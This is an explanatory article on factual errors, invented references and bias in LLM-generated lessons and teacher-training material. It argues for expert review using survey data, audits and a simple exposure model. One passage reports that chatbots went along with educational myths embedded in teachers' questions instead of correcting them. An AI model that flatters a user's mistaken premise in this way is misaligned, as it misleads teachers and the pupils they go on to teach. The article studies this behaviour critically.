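# Errors and Bias in AI-Generated Educational Content, and the Role of Expert Review in Teacher Training

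## How generated material reaches trainee teachers and pupils

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all run on LLMs. Teachers now use them to draft lesson plans, quizzes, worksheets and feedback, and researchers have used them to draft courses that train new tutors. Generated content, meaning teaching or training material that an LLM drafts wholly or mainly, can contain false statements or treat groups of people differently without good reason. These problems matter especially in teacher training because trainee teachers, who are in a teacher education programme and do not yet teach full time, are still forming the judgement needed to notice them and will go on to teach many pupils.

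### A lesson for new tutors

*Automatic Large Language Models Creation of Interactive Learning Lessons* (Lin, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that drafts short online lessons for people about to start tutoring middle school mathematics. They are novice tutors rather than trainee teachers, but the lessons serve a similar purpose to teacher training. The topics came from three lessons that human designers had already written: encouraging a pupil's independence, getting pupils to ask for help, and persuading them to turn on their cameras.

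A lesson designer found research articles on each topic. The team then gave them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, with a prompt listing the parts of a lesson: a title page with learning objectives, a scenario with questions, a section of instruction, another scenario, and a conclusion with a reading list. In some runs the model wrote the whole lesson at once. In others it wrote the lesson in up to five pieces, and the team included earlier pieces in the prompts for later ones. Working in pieces generally produced better lessons, but a mistake in an early piece can become part of the instructions for the next.

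Supplying the articles is a form of grounding, which means giving the model chosen documents to write from. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, which adds relevant documents or passages to the prompt. Grounding makes a draft more likely to follow the documents, but some sentences may still depart from them.

Two designers compared the drafts with their own lessons, and two experienced tutors scored them against a rubric. In one scenario, a tutor called Alex works with Jamie, who waits for answers instead of attempting the problem. The designers thought scenarios like this would save them a lot of time. Between them, the four readers also found many problems. Reading lists named works that do not exist, although the articles in the prompt contained genuine references. Some passages mixed up tutors and pupils, and one learning objective read "Outline how learners will generate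 or implement the tutoring strategy", as if the pupils were to do the tutoring. Quiz feedback usually explained the right answer but seldom explained why a particular wrong answer was wrong.

A designer could repair most of this easily. Lin and colleagues did not train anyone with the lessons, so the rest of the path is inferred. Suppose a draft goes out unrepaired, and its instruction section recommends a technique no research supports. The trainee has little reason to doubt it, since a reading list follows. She practises the technique in the second scenario, then uses it from her first session onward. Her pupils never see the training lesson, so they cannot trace the technique back to AI-generated text.

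### Why a fluent sentence can be false

LLMs handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025), in *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, a review of 70 empirical studies of LLMs in education, describe the core objective of such a model as predicting the most probable next token from the ones before it. Written out, the model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

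P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

The probability a language model assigns to a sentence does not directly depend on whether the sentence is true. True sentences often get a high probability anyway because people have written them many times. This helps a lot with common school topics, but less with topics that have little training text. Academic references all follow a similar pattern (a surname, a year, a title, a journal), so a model can produce a believable surname and title even when it has little information about a particular paper. Repetition also helps less where many people have written the same mistake. Delikoura and colleagues note that a model trained on a mix of accurate and misleading text is prone to reproduce the misleading part.

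An LLM usually states a wrong date as fluently and confidently as a right one. A student teacher who is unsure of a date may hedge or leave a gap, which lets a mentor see where to look.

Current systems are built on prediction, but developers train them further to give correct answers. Many models can also search the web, and reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they reply. In *DeanLLM*, Qian, Cheng and colleagues compared feedback from ten commercial models and found that reasoning models wrote more factual feedback than lightweight ones. The faults in GPT-4o's lessons therefore show what kind of fault to look for, but they are a poor guide to how often a model from late 2026 would invent a reference.

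### Kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is fluent output that is false, invented, or in conflict with the source or instructions the model was given. Qian and colleagues, who study feedback on students' work, sort hallucinations by what they conflict with.

Generated material can conflict with its source or instructions. For example, a pupil might hand in an essay that breaks off without a conclusion and get generated feedback that praises "your thoughtful conclusion". To catch this, the teacher has to read the feedback alongside the essay.

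Generated material can contradict itself, as when the answer key to a quiz gives B for question 4 but the explanation printed below it argues for C. A careful reader can notice the contradiction without opening another document, but may still need subject knowledge to decide which answer is right.

Generated material can contradict known facts even when it is internally consistent and follows the teacher's prompt exactly. For example, a science handout might say that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. Readers will notice the error only if they know that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, or if they look it up.

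A single error can belong to more than one kind. The invented reading lists conflict both with the articles in the prompt and with the fact that no such works exist. Delikoura and colleagues instead use four types, including the amalgamated hallucination, which merges several true facts into a false one. Classifying errors by what they conflict with is more useful for people who check teaching material, because it shows which sources they need to check against.

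### Bias

Content is biased when it systematically treats or portrays groups of people differently and relevant facts do not justify the difference. The justification matters in schools because teachers adapt material all the time. Teachers can reasonably give simpler texts to pupils who read two years behind the class, but it would be biased to give them to pupils with foreign surnames who read as well as their classmates.

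Some of the bias in generated material comes from the training data. A model that learns grammar from human writing also learns which names, dialects and jobs tend to occur together. Delikoura and colleagues cite research in which prompts with male-associated names produced more confident or positive assessments than equivalent prompts with female-associated names.

Tuning can add more bias. After the initial training, developers adjust a model using sample answers and people's ratings of competing answers. If the raters prefer gentle comments for pupils who are learning English, the tuned model will write more gentle comments for those pupils, including ones who would gain more from a blunt correction. Developers also use tuning to reduce bias, so the net effect may be more bias or less.

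The wording of a prompt also affects what a model generates. To get more helpful feedback on a pupil's paragraph, a teacher might mention that the pupil is called Maria, speaks Spanish at home and has parents who work nights. These details are irrelevant to whether the paragraph has a topic sentence, but the model uses them in generating every token of its reply. According to Delikoura and colleagues, instructing a model to act as a "teacher" or a "student" can also change its tone and reasoning, and some studies link assigned roles to more stereotyping. Researchers isolate such effects with matched-prompt tests, in which they change only one detail, such as the pupil's name or family income, and compare the outputs.

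Bias is harder to find than factual error because it can lie in a pattern across lessons that are each accurate. If twenty-nine of thirty generated lessons on great scientists were about European men, every date and discovery could still be correct, and a fact-checker would pass all thirty. Fact-checking is even less useful for invented scenarios, since it is neither true nor false that a pupil called Jamie lacks confidence. The bias would lie in which names are given to struggling pupils, and somebody would have to count across many scenarios to see it. Both designers in the tutoring study reported no biased or offensive content, which Lin and colleagues took as support for the lessons' "ethical reliability". That conclusion seems too strong, because the comparison covered only three lessons, which is enough to turn up an insulting sentence but far too few to reveal a pattern.

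### Three routes to the learner

Teachers edit much generated material before it reaches pupils, but editing is different from checking for errors. A teacher may improve a lesson by cutting an activity, swapping the examples and simplifying the vocabulary, yet leave a wrong definition in place.

Some generated material reaches pupils and trainee teachers unedited. A teacher may print a quiz five minutes before class, or a training provider may publish a batch of modules without reading each one. The first person to read the text closely is then a pupil or trainee who is still learning the subject. A single unedited module can also reach every trainee on a course.

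Nobody can read a live chatbot reply beforehand, because the text does not exist until the learner asks for it. Each pupil may get a different answer, so classmates are less likely to notice that one of them has received a bad one. A school can test the chatbot before term and read the logs afterwards, but any check made before the pupil sees a reply has to be automatic. Qian and colleagues designed DeanLLM to provide such a check. An LLM judge (an LLM that grades or checks another model's output) scores each piece of feedback, has the tutoring model rewrite poor ones, and selects the best version.

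Some tools send the model's suggestions to a tutor instead of directly to the pupil. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) describes a system that guides novice tutors while they teach. This relies on a beginner to spot a bad suggestion in the middle of a conversation.

### How many teachers use AI

A Gallup survey found that 59% of school educators in the United States used AI tools in the 2025–26 school year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). The year before, Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) put the figure at 60% of teachers, so growth seems to have stopped for now. Surveys by the trade newspaper Education Week show a similar pattern. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why* (Langreo, 2026) reports that use was 34% in 2023 and 32% in 2024, then rose to 61% in 2025. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo,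 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had held steady for a year.

These levels are uncertain because surveys disagree. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, in which 85% of teachers had used AI in 2024–25. Gallup's figure for the same year was 60%. The gap probably reflects differences in how the two surveys worded their questions and chose their respondents.

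Some of the best data on which tasks teachers use AI for comes from England. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* draws on Teacher Tapp, an app that polls teachers daily and received roughly 8,000 to 10,000 responses to its AI questions in November and December 2025. Only 12% of teachers had never used AI for schoolwork. Among those who had, 54% used it for lesson planning, 50% for quizzes, 46% for marking and 45% for test materials, but just 11% for delivering lessons. For the United States, Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* reports Gallup figures on what teachers used AI for at least monthly in 2024–25: preparing to teach (37%), making worksheets or activities (33%) and modifying materials to suit pupils' needs (28%). The two countries' percentages are not comparable because the English ones leave out non-users, but preparation was the most common use in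 both.

Having used AI for planning does not mean using it regularly, though. When Teacher Tapp asked teachers about their most recent lesson, 14% said they had planned it with AI, including just 1% who had planned it entirely that way. This suggests that lessons planned entirely by an LLM were still rare, at least in England, at the end of 2025. The survey does not measure how closely the other 13% checked the AI material they kept.

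Newer teachers are more likely to have used AI. In *Teaching for Tomorrow*, 69% of teachers with five years' experience or less had used it, compared with 55% of those with more than twenty years. The EdWeek Research Center's *AI and Teacher Preparation* (2026) surveyed people who teach current or prospective teachers at colleges and universities. Most programmes now offer at least some instruction on AI, according to *AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* (Klein, 2026), though this could mean a whole course or a single seminar.

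### Expert review and automation bias

In expert review, a person with subject and teaching knowledge checks generated content and can correct or reject it before anyone uses it. Skimming the layout or commenting after the lesson does not count.

The error rate and the detection rate measure how well review works. The error rate is the share of units that contain an error, and it means little unless the unit is stated. If one sentence in a fifty-sentence lesson is false, the error rate is 2% by sentence and 100% by lesson. The detection rate is the share of errors that a reader or reviewer notices.

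Spotting errors takes attention as well as knowledge. Because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking other evidence, a mathematics teacher who would immediately spot a wrong answer in a pupil's exercise book may miss it in an AI-generated answer key. Time pressure adds to the risk, since teachers can save time by checking less. Among the English teachers who had never used AI, Wespieser found that 35% thought it would not save time because the output needs checking.

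Bias can also pass from a model's output into the judgements or writing of the people who use it, even if they edit that output. This is called bias transfer. A teacher might read a term's worth of generated reports that call girls hard-working and boys talented, correct the worst of them, and still describe pupils this way when writing the next set by hand. A trainee has far less experience of pupils and lessons to check a suggestion against than an established teacher does, and if an LLM also drafted the training course, the course may contain the same mistake.

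## The argument for expert review of teacher training content

Experts have too little time to check everything an LLM writes, so training providers have to decide where checking does the most good. The argument for spending that time on teacher training runs as follows:

1. Generated content contains some errors.
2. Trainee teachers often fail to notice them.
3. Teachers pass on part of what they learn in training to many pupils.
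4. Therefore, a check by someone who can notice the errors is worth more here than in most places.

Claims 1 to 3 are empirical, so evidence could show any of them to be wrong. The conclusion follows from them by arithmetic and a judgement about how much expert time is worth spending to keep a wrong idea out of classrooms.

In *AI for social good*, Treleaven and Brown (2025) make a similar argument about courses for people in prison or on probation in the UK. Their programme, which uses an LLM to draft lessons, had more than 53,400 users by late 2024. They want a "professional in the loop" to edit and moderate the drafts, because models hallucinate and many of these learners have had little schooling. However, this is expert review only if the professional also knows the subject, and a probation officer may not know whether a lesson on electrical wiring is correct.

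### Generated content contains some errors

The argument for expert review holds if AI-generated content contains any errors, but the value of review depends heavily on the error rate. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) reports a test in which 70 students sat a mock statistics exam and an LLM wrote feedback on their answers. Although instructors had given the model the correct answers, 167 of the 2,389 pieces of feedback (7%) contained errors. These errors occurred in feedback on 25 of the exam's 38 tasks.

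*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a far lower rate. In this UK classroom trial, human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model built for teaching. The tutors flagged factual errors in 5 of the 3,617 messages it drafted, or 0.1%. One draft gave the wrong highest common factor, and another had a stray Chinese word in a sentence about triangles.

These rates differ about fiftyfold, partly because the tasks differ. A message prompting a pupil to look at a triangle again contains few claims that could be false, whereas feedback on a statistics answer may contain several. Training modules, which cite research and recommend techniques, are probably closer to the statistics feedback, but a provider would have to measure the rate for its own material.

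### Trainees often miss errors

Teachers perceive a pupil's error only when they know that the solution is incorrect, according to *Identifying and dealing with student errors in the mathematics classroom*. Trainees presumably also need to know that a statement in a training module is wrong to notice the error, but the module may be their main source on the topic. In an experiment described in Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's planted errors. Some checked an answer only if it clashed with what they already believed, which does not help people new to a subject.

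Errors about teaching are harder to look up than factual errors. Suppose a generated scenario shows a pupil who adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5, and the module explains this as carelessness. An experienced teacher would recognise the common misconception that you add fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators. Novice teachers could easily accept the wrong explanation, because they often struggle to diagnose the reasons behind pupils' misconceptions (*MisEdu-RAG*, 2026). *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) also describes trainees' pedagogical judgement as "still developing".

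Trainees may also trust AI too much. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026), a synthesis of research on automation and education, describes an "expertise paradox" in which novices rely on AI too much and experts too little. If this is right, novices are the least inclined to check generated material, even though they have the most need to.

### Teachers pass on what they know

There is fairly good evidence that gaps in teachers' knowledge affect what their students learn. *The impact of high school life science teachers' subject matter knowledge* (Chen, Sonnert and colleagues, 2020) reports on tests of 79 biology teachers and their 2,749 students in the United States. After controlling for earlier scores, the study found that students were more likely to get a question right if their teacher could answer it, and did better still if the teacher could also predict the most common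 wrong answer.

An earlier study of physical science, covering 181 middle school teachers and nearly 10,000 students, had similar results (Harvard Gazette, 2013). *Understanding Misconceptions*, the researchers' own account published by the American Federation of Teachers, reports that 12 of the 20 test questions had a very popular wrong answer. On those questions, classes gained much more when the teacher could identify that wrong answer than when the teacher knew only the right one. This matters for training content because an LLM might draft lessons on common misconceptions for trainees.

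These studies are correlational, and they concern what teachers know about science rather than false ideas they picked up in training. The best-known false idea about teaching is "learning styles", the theory that pupils learn better when lessons match their preferred mode, such as seeing or listening. Research does not support it. *The Stubborn Myth of "Learning Styles"* (Furey, 2020, Education Next) cites a 2016 study in which 67% of US teacher-preparation programmes required trainees to use learning styles in lesson-planning assignments. In a 2017 survey of 598 educators, 76% believed the theory. These educators could have learned it elsewhere, but the figures are consistent with errors in training lasting into teachers' careers.

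### Counting pupil exposures

A simple model puts these claims together. Let n be the number of checkable statements in a module, e the error rate per statement and d the reviewer's detection rate. Then:

expected errors left = n × e × (1 − d)

Now let T be the number of trainees who take the module, a the share of them who adopt a given error, and p the number of pupils each one goes on to teach:

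pupil exposures = n × e × (1 − d) × T × a × p

A hypothetical module with 200 checkable statements, of which 1% are wrong on average, would have an average of two errors. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would leave an average of 0.8. If 50 trainees take the module, half of them adopt each remaining error, and each trainee teaches 100 pupils, this would lead to an average of 0.8 × 50 × 0.5 × 100 = 2,000 pupil exposures to errors. A reviewer who catches 90% would reduce that to 500.

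| Review of the hypothetical module | Expected errors left | Chance of at least one | Pupil exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 87% | 5,000 |
| One reviewer, catches 60% | 0.8 | 55% | 2,000 |
| Two such reviewers, independent misses | 0.32 | 27% | 800 |
| Two such reviewers, shared blind spot | 0.63 | 47% | about 1,570 |
| One reviewer, catches 90% | 0.2 | 18% | 500 |

In this example, each uncaught error in the training module leads to 2,500 exposures. The same error in a worksheet for one class of 30 would reach at most 30 pupils. Review is worth more in teacher training because catching the error there prevents more than 80 times as many exposures.

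An exposure only means that a pupil has a teacher who holds the wrong idea, which may do no harm. A wrong date in a reading list will probably never come up in class, while bad advice on how to respond to quiet pupils could affect lessons every day. The adoption share is also close to a guess, and the result is directly proportional to it.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors, and their misses are independent, only 16% of errors (0.4 × 0.4) get past both. But independence is a strong assumption, because people with the same training tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge.

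Suppose 30% of the errors reflect a belief that both reviewers hold, so neither will flag them. To catch 60% of all errors, each reviewer must catch about 86% of the rest. Together they still miss 31% of all errors (the "shared blind spot" row in the table). Adding more reviewers who share that belief could never bring exposures below 1,500, because they would all miss the same errors.

A survey of university teachers in Ecuador suggests that shared misconceptions can be very common among educators. *Educational neuromyths in higher education* (Pesantez Aviles, Torres-Toukoumidis et al., 2026) asked 269 teachers about neuromyths, popular but unsupported beliefs about the brain and learning. Of these teachers, 90.7% agreed with matching lessons to learning styles, and 98.1% accepted at least one neuromyth. If a provider picked two reviewers at random from this group, there would be about an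 82% chance that both agreed with matching lessons to learning styles.

The sample was not representative, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The same teachers agreed with an average of 92% of the true statements about learning, but knowing many correct facts did not protect them from the myths, which is a greater worry for expert review. A provider would therefore do better to choose a second reviewer with different training, such as a cognitive psychologist alongside a teacher educator, than another colleague from the same department.

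### From technical faults to learning harms

The exposure formula counts each error once and leaves out what happens in the learner's mind. Delikoura and colleagues offer a model of that process, drawn from the 70 studies in their review. They adapt a theory of self-regulated learning, in which learners plan their work, monitor it and then reflect on the result. Their version has three stages:

- **Interaction.** The learner starts with a prompt instead of a plan. The model's fluent, humanlike reply seems authoritative, so she checks less.
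- **Monitoring.** She decides what to trust and how it fits with what she already knows. Hallucinations and bias can distort her understanding at this point, especially if she reads passively.
- **Outcome.** Her later work shows the effects, such as reliance on the tool, weaker independent skills or less creativity.

A trainee who lets a chatbot diagnose pupils' mistakes for a term gets less practice diagnosing them herself, so she is less able to question the chatbot's next diagnosis.

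Some of the studies support individual steps in the loop. In one, learners spent significantly less time revising a text when it was labeled as AI-written than when it was labeled as a peer's. The loop as a whole is more speculative. Delikoura and colleagues present it as an unvalidated conceptual model, and most of their evidence comes from short interventions, which cannot show harms building up over years. Most of the studies also used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old.

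The model describes students who chat with an LLM, so it fits a finished training module less well. Trainees who read a module don't write prompts, so only the monitoring stage applies to them. If the feedback loop is real, the adoption share would rise from one module to the next, and the formula would underestimate exposures. Expert review removes errors before trainees see them, so it works even if they read passively.

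### Human-written courses contain errors too

Critics of expert review can fairly ask why AI-generated content should require it when human-written content does not. People wrote and approved the official study materials for teacher licensing exams, yet Furey found that these materials referred to learning styles in 29 US states and the District of Columbia, and nearly all of them recommended adapting lessons to those styles.

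LLMs may even identify neuromyths better than educators do. In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues (2025) tested free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The models misjudged 26–27% of the neuromyths, while educators in most earlier studies misjudged 40–60%. But when the researchers built the same myths into teachers' questions, such as a request for resources for "my visual learners", the models failed to challenge the myth 51–66% of the time. Instructing the models to correct unsupported assumptions cut this to 14–24%. Newer models may well do better, but a course designer who believes a myth can still write it into the prompt.

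Generated content should therefore be compared with human-written content, and it may sometimes have fewer errors. That is a reason to review both kinds, since the exposure formula does not depend on who wrote the module. If human-written modules have more errors, they need more checking. LLMs do differ from human writers in speed. A provider can generate fifty modules in the time it once took to write one, and the number of qualified reviewers will not grow to match.

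### The time that review takes

Careful review takes up some of the time that AI is supposed to save. A draft that needs work can still save time overall, as the lesson designers in Lin and colleagues' study reported.

Whether expert review is worth the time depends on how many people use the material. If checking a statement takes two minutes, the hypothetical module takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. At a 60% detection rate, the reviewer prevents 3,000 exposures to errors, or 450 per hour. If the 50 trainees each did the same checking themselves, they would spend 333 hours in total and probably catch less. By contrast, a 20-statement worksheet for a single class of 30 pupils would take 40 minutes to check, and many teachers would reasonably settle for a quick look.

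### Reviewers who add errors or only go through the motions

Reviewers can also introduce errors. Someone who believes in learning styles might add a paragraph on them to a module that had rightly left them out. The formula ignores this, but even a small rate of wrong "corrections" matters because a module has far more true statements than false ones. If the 60% reviewer also introduces an error into one in every 200 correct statements, she removes 1.2 errors from the hypothetical module and adds about one, which cancels most of the benefit. Asking reviewers to cite a source for each substantive change would help, although the learning-styles case shows that textbooks can be wrong too.

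A reviewer may also approve content without examining it closely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with every answer already marked right or wrong, along with a plainly mistaken suggested score of 5 out of 10. When the work deserved 8, the teachers' marks were an estimated 22% further from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as coming from AI rather than a colleague. When it deserved 2, the label made no significant difference. Working out the right score required no subject knowledge, so expertise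 alone would not have solved the problem.

Cursory review can be worse than none if it makes trainees more trusting. Suppose a hurried reviewer catches only 10% of the errors, and an "expert reviewed" badge raises the adoption share from 50% to 60%. The hypothetical module produces 1.8 × 50 × 0.6 × 100 = 5,400 exposures, compared with 5,000 without review. With these adoption shares, review reduces exposures only if the reviewer catches more than about 17% of the errors. A provider can estimate its reviewers' detection rate by planting a few known errors in drafts, and should probably do so before advertising a course as expert reviewed.

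### Better models

If models keep improving, review may eventually stop being worth the time it takes. The formula partly supports this objection. With an error rate of 0.1% and no review, the hypothetical module would lead to 500 exposures, the same number as with a 1% error rate and a reviewer who catches 90% of errors. At the 0.1% rate, reading every statement prevents far fewer exposures per hour, so it may make sense to check only the advice that trainees are most likely to act on.

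Rare errors are also harder to catch. Automation researchers describe a paradox in which the more reliable a system becomes, the less alert and practised its human supervisors are when it fails. A reviewer who has read thirty flawless modules will probably read the next one less carefully.

A provider would also need evidence that its error rate is that low. If an expert checks 300 randomly chosen statements and finds no errors, the provider can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, which still allows for up to two errors on average in a 200-statement module. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the expert would have to check about 3,000 statements and find no errors. Both calculations assume that the expert misses nothing. Better models could therefore reduce expert review considerably, but providers would still need some of it to know how accurate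 the models are.

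## Audits of AI-written lessons for training tutors and teachers

Very few researchers have audited training that an LLM wrote for tutors or teachers. Stanford SCALE's *Teaching*, an online list of 178 studies on teachers' professional learning, provides rough evidence of this. Judging by titles, a run of 26 entries dated May 2024 to June 2025 includes no such audit. People who write training with an LLM tend to describe the process instead of counting errors. In *Designing a Course to Support P12 Educators in Using GenAI*, for example, staff at a US university explain how ChatGPT helped them draft a graduate course for serving teachers. They routinely checked its output and thought one assignment template lacked rigour and a link to classroom practice, so they took it through five versions and its marking rubric through eight. Their expert review was careful, but other providers cannot estimate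 from a description of it how many errors to expect.

The most detailed audit is still the study of lessons for new mathematics tutors by Lin and colleagues.

### Fifteen lessons for new tutors

Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o write 15 lessons, using five methods for each of their three topics. The methods differed in how many steps the model took to write a lesson. Each lesson has a title page, two scenarios with instruction between them, and a conclusion. The tutor responds to the first scenario and justifies the response before reading any instruction, then applies the instruction in the second.

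| Steps | Division of the lesson | Average score (out of 17) | Lessons with authentic references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything at once | 10.67 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | Title page and first scenario's description; the rest | 12.00 | 0 of 3 |
| 3 | Title page and first scenario; instruction; second scenario and conclusion | 14.67 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | Title page; first scenario; instruction; second scenario and conclusion | 14.00 | 1 of 3 |
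| 5 | Each part separately | 13.33 | 0 of 3 |

The scores come from a rubric of 17 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the objectives were clear and whether the references were authentic. Two experienced tutors first rated the lessons separately, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72. Kappa corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

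If two raters would agree on 60% of ratings by chance, a kappa of 0.72 means they agreed on about 89%. The tutors settled their disagreements in discussion with a third reviewer.

Going from one step to three added 12 points across the three lessons. Half of those points came from the instruction section, where the writing became plainer and better grounded in teaching theory. The differences between three, four and five steps are too small to interpret because each average is based on only three lessons.

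No method fixed the references, and only one lesson in 15 had authentic ones. The highest-scoring lesson, on turning on cameras, got 16 out of 17, losing a point for its references. A provider that published every lesson scoring 15 or more would have published it. Most of the other criteria concern structure and style, so a high score is weak evidence that a lesson is accurate.

The two lesson designers read only the three-step versions. They disliked the generic quiz feedback, the confusion of tutors with learners, and the instruction sections, which one designer called "overly long" and lacking "a logical backbone". One passage recommended the Science Writing Heuristic without explaining it. A novice tutor could not use that advice, and the citation beside it might make her blame herself for not understanding it.

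Nobody ran a matched-prompt test on the lessons or measured what trainees learned from them, and several generations of models have appeared since GPT-4o.

### Why real papers did not prevent invented references

Even with grounding, the model writes the reading list token by token, with no separate step that copies references from the supplied articles, so patterns from its training can override what the articles contain. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation, but other research supports part of it.

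Abbas, Zia and Windridge (*Cited but Unused*, 2026) measured how often models answer from their training when the answer is in the documents supplied. They changed a fact throughout the documents and asked the question again. If a date was changed from 1969 to 1999, for example, a model that still answered 1969 must have got it from training. Across six small open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims tested. In the four largest, at least 89% of these answers still came with a citation, although the cited document now contradicted them. Software that checks whether a source supports a claim did no better than chance at spotting these answers.

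A citation in a training module is therefore weak evidence that the sentence before it came from the source. How far this applies to leading models, which are much larger, is unclear. Within one family, bigger models relied on training more often, but the biggest also flagged the conflict in about a quarter of cases. Memory from training may not fully explain wrong citations. *FACTUM* (2026) argues that they also depend on how a model combines that memory with the text it is given.

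Models can cite reliably when the task is narrower. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, gave 11 models the titles and abstracts of 30 papers and told them to cite at most ten, all from that list. On average, no model invented more than 1.2% of its references. Most of these models were newer than GPT-4o, so the instructions may not fully explain the low rate. A training provider could easily copy the method by giving the model a numbered list of approved references and having ordinary software insert the full entries.

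A reading list can be narrow even if all the papers on it are real. The models in this experiment favoured the same papers, and the most-cited tenth received 23–30% of citations, compared with about 16% under random choice. Eight human experts did not share a comparable preference when given a subset of the same lists. The papers were about machine learning, but if the pattern holds in education, trainees at many colleges could end up reading the same few studies.

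### How often newer models invent references

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply a missing reference for passages from biomedical papers, without web search. Among the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses cited papers that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes, and 31.8% were correct in every detail. Across all 26 models, the share of responses citing papers that could not be found ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references could not be found.

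Even references to real papers were often wrong. GPT-4o, the model behind the tutoring lessons, gave a real paper with a working identifier in 47.1% of responses, but listed the right authors for only 29.8% of those papers. Models typically got the first author right and made up the co-authors, an error that a reviewer would miss by checking only that the paper exists.

The test was hard because the prompt required a complete reference, and a suitable real paper may not always have existed. Of the 69 passages, 50 originally appeared in print with an invented reference. The newest model tested came out in May 2026, and later models may do better.

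Web search reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses cited by ten systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Between 3% and 13% had probably never existed. "Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, did worse on average than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). Even when an address works, the page may not support the claim.

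These studies count individual references, while Lin and colleagues judged whole lists. If a model invents each reference with probability r, and errors are independent, the chance that all eight references in a list are genuine is (1 − r)⁸.

| What the model had | Share invented | Chance that a list of eight is all genuine |
|---|---|---|
| A passage with a gap, no search (Topaz and colleagues, 2026 models) | 35.3% | 3% |
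| Ordinary web search (Rao and colleagues) | 4.8% | 67% |
| Thirty papers to choose from (Alemohammad and colleagues) | at most 1.2% | at least 91% |

By the same formula, if each lesson has eight references, a fabrication rate of only about 29% would leave just one list in 15 clean, meaning free of invented references. Errors probably cluster in some lessons, which would make clean lists somewhat more common than the table shows.

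### Simulated pupils

Some AI-generated training takes the form of a conversation with a simulated pupil, an LLM that plays a child so that trainees can practise teaching. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this is appealing because trainees can rehearse often, with no risk to real children and with time to think before they reply.

The simplest way to build a simulated pupil is to write a prompt. *TutorUp* (2025) used prompts to create disengaged pupils for novice online tutors. For *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (2026), Cao, Nguyen and colleagues wrote a profile and some sample replies for "Josh", a fifth-grader trying to find a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8. Fifteen trainee teachers at a US university each talked to Josh five times, for 10 to 15 minutes. Some complained of Josh "talking too much"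 or "being too smart", which made it harder to practise drawing out a pupil's thinking. Two TutorUp users also found its pupils "too smart".

Cao and colleagues then tried three ways of making Josh more realistic:

- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on examples, in this case 1,296 pupil utterances, mostly from tutoring chats and classroom transcripts.
- **A multi-agent system** has one model draft Josh's reply, another criticise it and a third rewrite it.
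- **Preference training** shows the model pairs of replies and trains it towards the more childlike one. Other models wrote the 150 pairs.

All three beat the original prompt, with no significant difference between them. However, the researchers judged realism by the same criteria that guided the multi-agent system and the preference training, which probably biased the results in favor of both.

The versions also led people to teach differently. In interviews with five trainees and three researchers, the fine-tuned Josh's short answers prompted open questions such as "How did you do it?" When Josh seemed very unsure, three of the eight participants switched to direct instruction. A flaw in the simulation can therefore change which skill a trainee practises.

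### How simulated pupils differ from real ones

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated replies with those of real middle school pupils. They gave a model part of an online mathematics tutoring chat and had it write the pupil's next message. When the real pupil had made an error, prompted models made the same error only 1–3% of the time, and fine-tuned models 5–8%. Even a model given a summary of the pupil's behaviour in that same conversation reached 19%.

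This test is demanding because a real pupil might not make the same error twice. For teacher training, a simulated pupil only has to make errors that some real pupils make. But prompted models scored badly largely because they gave too many correct answers, which leaves a trainee little to diagnose. The models also wrote too much, with one prompted version averaging 10.9 words a message, compared with 4.1 for real pupils.

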